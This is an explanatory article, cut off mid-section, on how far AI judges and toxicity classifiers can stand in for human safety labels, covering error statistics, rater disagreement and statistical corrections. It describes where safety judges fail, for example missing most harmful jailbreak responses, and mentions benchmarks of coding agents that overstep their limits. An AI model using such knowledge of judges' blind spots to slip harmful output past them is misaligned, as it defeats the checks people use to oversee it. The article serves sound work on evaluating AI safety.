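# Proxy labels from AI judges and classifiers in safety evaluation: when they can stand in for human labels

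## Proxy labels and the reference labels they replace

Safety evaluators often send thousands of prompts to a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) and count the harmful outputs, such as instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. A reference label is a person's judgement of whether an output is harmful, made under a fixed rubric, or written set of criteria. This judgement is what the evaluation sets out to measure. A proxy label is a judgement made by software in the person's place.

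Two kinds of software produce proxy labels. A toxicity classifier, such as the publicly available Detoxify, is trained on texts that people have labelled and scores how abusive a new text is. A prompted AI judge is a general language model that receives the rubric together with the output and returns a verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the move from classifiers to prompted models in content moderation. Platforms used to have people label examples under a policy and then train a classifier on the labels, but they can now put the policy text directly into a model's prompt. Both kinds of software flag some harmless outputs and miss some harmful ones, so the word "judge" can refer to either.

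Evaluators use AI judges mostly to save time and money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation exceptionally slow and costly and tested GPT-4 as a substitute. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes about which of two answers was better, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The test focused on helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had largely neglected safety, but expected the method to work for it with a changed prompt.

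Safety researchers now use AI judges widely. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, find AI judges in safety benchmarks, in automated red-teaming (the search for prompts that make a model misbehave) and in live guardrails. They grant that a judge can spare people from reading traumatic material, but argue that the field has adopted judges faster than it has checked them. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or try to correct it with rules of thumb, such as asking the same question in several wordings.

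### Three uses of a judge

How much a judge's errors matter depends on how the evaluator uses its labels. When the labels are used to estimate a failure rate, the share of outputs in a target population whose reference label is "harmful", a harmful output that the judge misses cancels out a harmless one that it flags. Errors don't cancel when the judge filters outputs, because each error affects what a user gets to see. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study filtering in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. They use an easily computed toxicity score to determine which candidate responses a model may return, but the harm they want to limit is harm as people would rate it.

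The remaining use of proxy labels is to compare two systems. Errors that the judge makes equally often on both systems partly cancel in the difference between their scores, but errors that fall mainly on one system can reverse the ranking.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) measures success separately for estimation and filtering, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The measure for estimation is the judge's rate minus the human rate, while the measure for filtering is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human raters would make the same allow-or-suppress decision.

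### A worked example

In an invented example, people label 1,000 outputs of a chat system and an AI judge labels the same 1,000. Outputs with both kinds of label make up the labelled sample.

| Reference label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it passes (912 of 950, or 96%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful (45 of 83, or 54%).

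The judge labels 957 of 1,000 outputs correctly. Its accuracy of 95.7% is only slightly higher than the 95% that a judge would get by never flagging anything.

The evaluator then runs the judge on 10,000 more outputs that nobody has labelled (the unlabelled pool), and it flags 830 of them. The raw judge rate, meaning the share flagged before any correction, is therefore 8.3%. If the pool resembles the sample, the true failure rate is 5%, so the raw rate is too high by two thirds. This happens because there are so many harmless outputs. The judge wrongly flags 4% of the 9,500 harmless outputs, or 380, and misses only 50 harmful ones.

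Used as a filter, the same judge would withhold 830 outputs, about 380 of them harmless, and let through about 50 harmful ones. If a second system had a true failure rate of 2.5%, half that of the first, the judge would flag about 6.2% of its outputs, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The flagged rates rank the two systems correctly, but the second system's rate is only about a quarter lower than the first's, even though its true failure rate is half as high.

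### What to settle before testing a judge

These figures are meaningful only once the evaluator has defined the reference label. Defining it takes several decisions, which evaluators often make by default.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that "toxicity" is a construct nobody observes directly, so any recorded label, including a human annotation, only stands in for it. One of their examples is a model that predicts the cost of medical care when its users care about medical need. A reference label is in this sense already a proxy. Statistical correction can bring a judge's results closer to the reference label, but it cannot correct for any gap between that label and what the evaluator meant to measure.

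Human raters and the AI judge must also answer the same question, but they don't always. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that validated AI judges against the same set of human ratings of text summaries. The human raters had compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. The judges received different instructions and scales from the raters, including one scale from 1 to 100, and one paper gave its judge no definition of fluency. Small differences in wording also matter when people rate harm. *Just a strange pic* (2025), on AI-generated images, asked raters separately about harm to themselves and harm to others, and the gap between the two answers differed significantly between women and men. If raters are asked only whether an image is "harmful", each has to choose which of those questions to answer.

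The evaluator must also specify the population, including the prompts, the system and the sampling method, because precision depends on how common harmful outputs are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge in the example would have a precision of 96% if half of all outputs were harmful, but 10% if one in 200 were. Agreement figures from samples balanced between harmful and harmless items therefore overstate how well a judge will perform on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare.

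Human labels also depend partly on who does the rating. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher scores, and those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. But rater traits alone explained only about 2% of the variance in scores, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Ratings varied most on prompts of moderate to high harm. Li and colleagues treat this variation as information about people's values, whereas common practice averages it away as noise. They deliberately included many borderline prompts, so the set has more contested cases than a typical evaluation would.

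Low agreement between raters is common in this field. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports alpha, an agreement score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, for several existing datasets. Alpha is 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. Age and other demographic traits helped predict the toxicity ratings but did little to help predict the safety ratings, so a more diverse pool of raters will not explain all of the disagreement.

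The usual way to turn several ratings into one label is a majority vote, but *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) points out that this can systematically under-represent the views of raters in a minority. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem with questions that force a choice. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible has to pick one, and the label then doesn't show the rater's doubt. In their simulations, the decision to allow or suppress an item based on a single rating differed from the decision based on the whole rater population for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item helped more in choosing a good judge than anything else they varied, and one rating with a "maybe" option did about as well as three without it. The 30% is probably high for everyday outputs, because most of those are plainly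 harmless, while the simulated items included every possible split among raters.

The same work tests five commercial models as judges on real comments. Choosing the judge by its agreement with the majority label, as evaluators normally do, led to a filter that performed 34% worse than the best available. This loss appears if 30% of the raters who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", but the data could not show the actual share. At 20% or below, the normal method picked the best judge.

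*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how one production system handles these decisions. Experts on each policy review the description given to the AI labeller and label a test set that it must pass. The team compares its prevalence figures with the majority vote of three human reviewers, publishes a metric only if the gap is within a tolerance set for that policy, and repeats the check as policies, content and models change. The choice of human standard still matters in this system, because the majority vote of three reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer.

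### Raters who see the verdict first

The last decision is whether raters see the judge's verdict before they give their own. Showing it first seems to save work, because raters review a suggestion instead of labeling from scratch.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggested labels affects human labeling. In their pre-registered experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. The crowd's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% among unaided raters and by 81% to 87% among those who saw the suggestions, depending on how the interface displayed them. The suggestions did not make the raters faster.

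Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4's tags were identical in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd and 0.79 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions. The unaided crowd had found one theme 4 times in 200 excerpts, while the crowd that had seen the suggestions found it 19 times.

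These were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might be harder to sway. But experts can be swayed too. The raters in the study by Zheng and colleagues were mostly graduate students, and they were willing to change their vote in 34% of the cases where they disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its reasoning.

Suppose the raters in the worked example see the judge's flags and go along with half of its 38 false ones. They now label 69 outputs in the sample harmful, which raises the measured failure rate from 5% to 6.9%. The judge's measured precision rises from 54% to 77%, and its measured accuracy from 95.7% to 97.6%. The judge and the outputs have not changed, but the raters are no longer independent of the judge, and no formula applied afterwards can show how far their labels moved.

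The remedy is cheap. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harm in AI counselling, two domain experts gave their verdicts without knowing the model's.

### When an AI label serves as the reference

So far, the reference label has come from a human. Some evaluators use a model to produce the reference label too, and there is a reasonable case for this.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) observes that the policies large platforms write for frontline reviewers are meant to be black-and-white codes that leave as little as possible to personal judgement. Several of the researchers are from Zentropi, the company behind the labelling model the paper describes. If an evaluation tests how such a code applies to a given output, differences between reviewers are errors, and a model that applies the code consistently may label outputs more accurately than tired people do. *Are We on the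 Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) goes further, arguing that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth in some settings.

Another argument is that a strong model can grade a weaker one. Wahi (2026) took this approach for a code-quality benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. Senior engineers scored 15 software directories and resolved their differences by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39 directories, since the alternative was to have no benchmark.

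Several validation studies seem to support using AI judges' labels in place of human labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labeled 90 responses, with two people labeling each response, and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71, close to the kappa between the human raters. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges exactly matched three people's severity scores for final responses in 86.7% of cases, while the people matched one another in 84.3%.

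Parity of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the samples are small (80 balanced items in *Chain of Risk*) and an average can hide a category in which the judge fails. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the judge matched a human rater on 35 of the 38 responses that the rater had marked as compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 marked as "safe help". With a single rater, we can't tell whether the judge or the rater misapplied the category, but an evaluator who used the judge's labels as the reference would never have seen the disagreement. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge agreed with the experts on up to 86.8% of items, much as in *EUDAIMONIA*, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, never rose above 0.39.

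The main objection, which Wahi concedes, is that on most of the benchmark a judge's score reflects agreement with a calibrated model's labels and not directly with people. This matters because models tend to make the same errors rather than independent ones. When Schroeder and colleagues also scored the labels of a second model, Llama, its F1 was 0.44 against the unaided human crowd and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. In the worked example, if a stronger model made the same 38 false flags and the same 5 misses as the judge, the judge would appear 100% accurate against that model's labels, and both would put the failure rate at 8.3%.

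An AI judge's consistency does not show that its labels match human ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Chehbouni and colleagues add that AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. This can hide real differences of opinion on contested subjects such as hate speech.

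Strong models do not always agree either, so the choice of reference model can decide the result. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges agreed fairly well on violence and extremism but poorly on most criteria for what it calls operational misuse. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found substantial disagreement between leading models on privacy judgements. Giving the models human annotations for the same prompt increased agreement between every pair and brought their judgements closer to the researchers' carefully made labels. In one condition, however, the annotations included human labels for the response being judged, so the judge's labels were no longer independent of the human ones.

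An AI label can be the reference when the question is about a model, such as whether a small judge reproduces a large one's labels or whether a new version of a judge behaves like the old one. Chen and colleagues used an AI label as the reference in a toxicity experiment, as a cheap stand-in for human scores. When the question is how often people would find a system's outputs harmful, even a strong model is another judge whose labels need to be checked against a human-labelled sample.

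### Four independence assumptions

Once evaluators have decided what counts as the reference label, they can use a labelled sample to find a judge's errors and help correct for them, provided certain independence assumptions hold.

- **Judge and labels.** Nobody has trained, tuned or selected the judge on the labels that check it. Chen and colleagues state this openly as an assumption about their scoring model.
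- **Selection and harmfulness.** Whether an output gets a human label does not depend on how harmful it is, except in ways that the evaluator knows and can undo. A sample of outputs that users complained about fails this test.
- **Errors and system.** The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the system under evaluation as for the one whose outputs people labelled.
- **Judge and judge.** Where several judges vote, one judge's mistake on an output does not make the same mistake by another more likely.

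## Measuring the judge's errors against human labels

To measure how often a judge is wrong, the evaluator draws a random sample of outputs from the population under study. People label these outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge labels the same outputs. Comparing the two sets of labels gives a table like the one in the worked example.

Both error rates are estimated from a sample, so each needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for proportions, gives 95% intervals in the example of 79% to 96% for sensitivity and 94.6% to 97.1% for specificity. Sensitivity is less certain because it is estimated from only 50 harmful outputs, and labelling more harmless ones would not help. But the uncertainty in specificity has a larger effect on the raw judge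 rate. In a pool of 10,000 outputs with 500 harmful ones, the specificity interval implies 280 to 520 false flags, while the sensitivity interval implies 390 to 480 correct ones.

Random sampling requires many human labels when harm is rare. If 0.5% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five harmful outputs, and a judge that catches all five could still have a true sensitivity of 57%. Labelling only the outputs the judge flags takes fewer labels but can't reveal the harmful outputs the judge missed.

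### Errors by category and type of output

The evaluator should also calculate the error rates for each category of harm. Suppose that 30 of the 50 harmful outputs in the example are violent threats and 20 are dangerous financial advice, and that all five outputs the judge missed are financial advice. Sensitivity is then 100% for threats but 75% for advice, with an interval from 53% to 89%. Twenty outputs are too few for a precise estimate, but the five misses are a reason to collect more labels in that category.

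Some harm categories seem to be harder for judges than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested whether six judges gave the same verdict on a response after it was translated into other languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts, agreement across languages (alpha) was 0.80 on violence and related harms but 0.46 on operational misuse, which includes advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the operational-misuse responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. But if the human rubric allowed careful financial advice, a judge that applied Haiku's standard would make most of its false flags in that category.

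The judge's errors need a separate breakdown by output type, because a judge may label refusals and full compliance accurately but mislabel answers in between, such as the "safe help" responses described earlier.

### The same judge when harm is rarer

Some figures other than precision also depend on how common harm is. In the table below, the judge from the worked example labels two pools of 10,000 outputs, with the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

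| | 5% harmful | 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 380 of 9,500 | 398 of 9,950 |
| Raw judge rate | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Precision | 54% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy if the judge never flagged anything | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with human labels | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The true failure rate is ten times lower in the second pool, but the raw judge rate falls by less than half. The raw rate there is almost nine times the true rate, because nine in ten flags are false. Accuracy rises slightly because the judge does better on harmless outputs, which make up more of the second pool.

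Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the general formula. If *x* is the true failure rate, then

raw judge rate = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

If a developer eliminated every harmful output, the first term would be zero, but the rate measured by the judge in the example would fall only to 4%.

The formula also implies that if the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the difference between their raw rates equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.86, so the raw difference is 86% of the true difference.

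### What agreement statistics leave out

Judges with the same accuracy can give very different estimates of the failure rate, because accuracy doesn't distinguish missed harmful outputs from harmless ones wrongly flagged. The judge in the worked example makes 43 mistakes on 1,000 outputs, so it is 95.7% accurate, but its estimated failure rate is 8.3% when the true rate is 5%. A second judge with the same accuracy could miss 38 harmful outputs and wrongly flag 5 harmless ones, for an estimate of 1.7%. A third could miss 22 and wrongly flag 21, for an estimate of 4.9%.

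Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this problem. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own rate of flagging but placed the flags at random. For the judge in the example it is 87.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.66. The third judge reports a nearly perfect rate but has a kappa of only 0.54. Its correlation with the human labels is also lower, at 0.54 against 0.68. An evaluator who chose by either statistic would pick the judge that overstates failures by two thirds. However, the third judge's errors cancel only near this failure rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, it would report 2.5%.

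Correlation also does not reveal a constant bias in a judge's scores. A judge that scores every output 20 points too high on a 100-point scale correlates perfectly with the raters, but it will flag too many outputs at any fixed threshold.

Kappa also falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the judge has not changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) introduces the term "kappa deflation" for the gap between raw agreement and kappa. In the example, the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.78 when the failure rate drops to 0.5%. In an extreme case from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree*, one judge's answers on whether a response was a refusal agreed 99.89% of the time across languages, but alpha was 0.00. The judge almost never answered yes, so nearly all of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

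Rarity can therefore explain a low kappa, but it can't make kappa negative. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on one kind of violation. It reports −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds, and attributes these values largely to rarity. Kappa is negative only when the judge flags real violations at a lower rate than it flags acceptable behaviour. Where violations are few and raw agreement is high, that almost certainly means the judge caught none of them. The sample may have held too few violations to show that the judge is unreliable on them, but it gives no evidence that the judge is reliable either.

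Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 93% in both pools above. They simulated choosing among three random judges at a time. Selecting the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked systems best in 75% of runs, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. About half of the simulated judges were worse than chance, so the gain may differ among realistic candidates.

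One of their real cases shows the limits of the measure. On 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations, judge A had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, while judge B had 57% and 92%. B has the higher accuracy, but A has the higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because it preserves more of the true difference between systems. But by their counts A flagged 19.6% of the responses and B 11.6%, so B's uncorrected rate is much closer to the true 8.3%. A also has little advantage for comparing systems, because its more frequent flags add random variation. A calculation from the same counts suggests that an evaluator would need about as many outputs with A as with B to detect a small difference.

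An evaluator should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, with their intervals and the share of harmful outputs in the labelled sample. Readers can calculate every other statistic here from those figures, but can't recover the figures from accuracy or kappa alone.

### Four judges on the same jailbreak responses

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured how much judges' errors can change the numbers in safety papers. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response, and a judge usually decides which responses are harmful.

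The study used 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the reference. The four judges were the dedicated classifier released with HarmBench and three small, freely available language models prompted to say whether the response complied with the harmful request. Gao reports precision and recall (also called sensitivity). The last column below is calculated from those figures and the study's counts.

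| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Human majority | | | 45% |

Depending on the judge, the same responses would give a 53% success rate in one paper and 3% in another. Success rates from different judges are not comparable unless the papers also give the judges' error rates. Precision alone is not enough, since the judge with the highest precision missed more than four fifths of the harm. With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, an attack that succeeded every time would score about 6%, so a low published rate may reflect a strong defence or a judge that rarely detects harm.

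Gao proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well here for the classifier because it misses almost nothing. The correction lowers its estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowers the estimate from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't account for low recall.

Precision measured on one system also doesn't apply to another with a different failure rate. If a defence cut the true success rate to 3% and the classifier kept its sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 84%, the classifier would flag 18% of responses. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would only lower that to 15%. The real error might be smaller, since a well-defended model mostly gives plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the responses in a benchmark. But error rates can also get worse on new material,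 and Gao cites a study in which judges' accuracy fell when the attack, model or data changed.

We can conclude little from these results about the strongest current judges. The prompted models were small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so some of the missed harm may come from the wording. HarmBench's creators also built the test set to validate the classifier, so the comparison may favor it. The arithmetic still applies to other judges, so any difference in their error rates produces a difference in reported success.

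### Testing the judge as one more rater

Human raters also make mistakes, so an evaluator may want to know whether the judge is any worse than they are. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether the judge represents a group of raters as well as a member of that group does.

The evaluator has at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, then leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, the evaluator compares how well the judge and the left-out rater agree with the remaining raters. The evaluator then calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge, counting ties towards both. The judge beats that rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus ε, an allowance for the higher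 cost of human labels. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore do somewhat worse than a person and still pass, and it gets the most leeway when compared with experts, who cost the most.

The study tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but results varied within a single task. When rating images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape features such as asymmetry. A failure may reflect an unclear rubric rather than a poor judge, because the test is harder to pass when the human raters disagree widely among themselves.

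A pass justifies treating the judge as a plausible extra rater on items like those in the test. Calderon and colleagues say researchers can then confidently rely on the judge's annotations, which is too strong when harm is rare. For example, three raters might agree on all of 100 outputs, five of them harmful, while the judge never flags anything. The judge ties with each rater on 95 outputs and loses on five, so its share of ties and wins is 0.95 and each rater's is 1.00. With ε at 0.1, the judge's share has to be significantly above 0.90, and it is. The judge therefore counts as beating all three raters and passes, even though its labels give a failure rate of zero.

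Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for imbalanced labels, which an evaluation of rare harm should use instead of the plain version. Even if a judge validly passes the test, the uncorrected rate computed from its labels may still be inaccurate. Different people tend to make different mistakes, which partly average out when many of them share the labeling, whereas a single judge applies the same bias to all 10,000 outputs in the pool.

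### When experts barely agree

All of these checks need raters who agree well enough to provide a reference label, and in some safety work they barely do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the expert label on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

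To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, about the same as a coin flip. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig's team kept only those judgements, and only when the proposals' scores differed by at least two points.

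A judge's score on such a task has to be compared with the human figure, which is itself uncertain. For many pairs of proposals, no second researcher had scored both, so the 77% combines scores by different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, according to the post that accompanied *TASTE*. The researchers had also discussed the proposals, while the models judged alone. One of the paper's authors accepted, in reply to a reader, that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

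Fable 5's 60% is only just above what guessing could produce on 92 pairs. The model matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different research questions but, by subtraction, on only about a quarter of the 18 where both answered the same question. Contrary to the rubric's instructions, the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

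## Correcting the judge's failure rate with human labels

In the worked example, the judge flags 8.3% of the pool, but the true failure rate is 5%. A real evaluator would not know the true rate, but could see from the labelled sample how often the judge errs in each direction. Older fields already have methods for using such a sample. Epidemiologists estimate a medical test's sensitivity and specificity, then work backwards from the share of people who test positive to the share who have the disease. Survey statisticians compare a cheap measurement with an accurate one on a few cases, then subtract the cheap measurement's average error from its average over all cases. Researchers have recently applied both methods to AI judges.

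### The bias of the raw judge rate

Subtracting the true failure rate *x* from the earlier formula for the raw judge rate gives its bias, the amount by which it is wrong on average:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*) − (1 − sensitivity) × *x*.

In the example, false flags make up 3.8% of all outputs and misses make up 0.5%, so the bias is 3.3 percentage points.

False flags and misses cancel when the share of harmful outputs, *x*, equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 28.6% for the judge in the example. The judge overstates the failure rate when harm is rarer than that and understates it when harm is more common.

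Running the judge on more outputs doesn't reduce the bias. With 10,000 outputs in the pool, the usual 95% interval around the raw judge rate runs from 7.8% to 8.8%. With 100,000 it would run from 8.1% to 8.5%, which looks more precise but still excludes the true rate of 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated how often such uncorrected intervals contain the true value. They estimated the share of correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the arithmetic is the same. The simulated judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it labelled 1,000 outputs in each simulation. They ran 10,000 simulations at each true rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of five points. At most of these rates, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. This judge's errors cancel at a true rate of 75%, so an evaluator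 who happened to test it near that rate would not have noticed the problem.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the formula for the raw judge rate and solves it for *x*:

*x* = (raw judge rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the rate at which the judge would flag outputs even if none were harmful. In the example, subtracting this 4% leaves 4.3%. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J (0.86 in the example), scales this up to the corrected failure rate of 5%.

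If the evaluator knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, this estimate would be unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples. In practice, the evaluator estimates both from the labelled sample, and dividing by an estimated number adds a small bias. This bias is less than a hundredth of a percentage point in the example, but it can be much larger with very few labels.

The formula has no solution when J is zero, because such a judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its flags carry no information. When J is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates.

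When harm is rare, the correction can also produce a negative failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, so the example's judge flags 4.43% of the pool. If the labelled sample puts specificity at 95.4% instead of the true 96%, an error of about one standard error, the estimated failure rate is −0.2%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero, so a reported rate of zero may mean only that the failure rate is too small to distinguish from the judge's false flags.

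### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The Rogan–Gladen estimate depends on three measured rates, and each adds to its variance. (The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from its average, is the square root of the variance.) Lee and colleagues give the formula

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + (1 − *x*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *x*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / J².

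Here *r* is the raw judge rate, *N* is the size of the pool, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the labelled sample.

In the example, the standard error is 0.81 percentage points. About 75% of the variance comes from specificity, 16% from the pool and 9% from sensitivity.

The 1,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.69 points, so adding 10,000 AI verdicts by this method makes the estimated failure rate less precise.

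Lee and colleagues adjust the counts before computing the confidence interval, because the plain formula can be unreliable in small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the pool. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 3.4% to 6.7%. In their simulation with 200 human labels, such intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every rate.

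#### Dividing labels between harmful and harmless outputs

The same variance formula shows how an evaluator could divide a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*r* − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

More labels should go to the type of output on which the judge errs more often, and to the more common type. Because nobody knows the error rates beforehand, the procedure starts with a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each type, and uses the results to divide the remaining labels. In the simulation, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

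For the judge in the example, the rule gives a sample with about seven harmless outputs for every harmful one. With 1,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.81 points, compared with 1.02 for an equal split. But the original random sample, with 19 harmless outputs for every harmful one, also gives 0.81. When harm is rare, the rule is mainly useful for avoiding balanced samples and offers little improvement on random ones.

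The rule is also hard to follow without existing labels, since no one knows which outputs are harmful until people have labelled them. If 5% of outputs are harmful, finding 125 of them would take about 2,500 labels. The rule is more useful to an evaluator who already has a set of labelled harmful outputs from the same system.

### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed PPI for scientific data, such as predicted protein structures, where a model's predictions are plentiful and laboratory measurements are scarce. They note that, for an average, PPI is the same as survey statisticians' difference estimator. *AutoEval Done Right* (2025) applies the method to evaluating AI models, including comparing chatbots.

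The estimate of a failure rate is

PPI estimate = pool flag rate − (sample flag rate − sample human rate).

The sample flag rate is the share of the labelled sample that the judge flags, and the sample human rate is the share that people label harmful. The judge's average error is the sample flag rate minus the sample human rate. In the example, the judge flags 83 outputs in the sample and people label 50 harmful, so the average error is 3.3 points. Subtracting this error from the pool's flag rate of 8.3% gives a corrected failure rate of 5%.

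PPI doesn't use sensitivity or specificity, and it is unbiased however poor the judge is. If the pool and the labelled sample are both random draws from the same population, their flag rates have the same average over repeated draws, so these averages cancel in the formula. That leaves the average of the sample human rate, which is the true failure rate.

A judge that flagged everything would therefore not harm the PPI estimate. Its failure rate for the pool would be 100%, its average error on the labelled sample would be 95 percentage points, and PPI would subtract the second from the first to get 5%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would be undefined, because J would be zero.

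The argument depends on two of the independence assumptions listed earlier. The evaluator must finalise the judge before using the labels, and must choose the outputs for labelling at random. Otherwise the judge's average error in the labelled sample may differ from its average error in the pool.

### Why an accurate judge gives plain PPI no gain

The variance of the PPI estimate has two parts:

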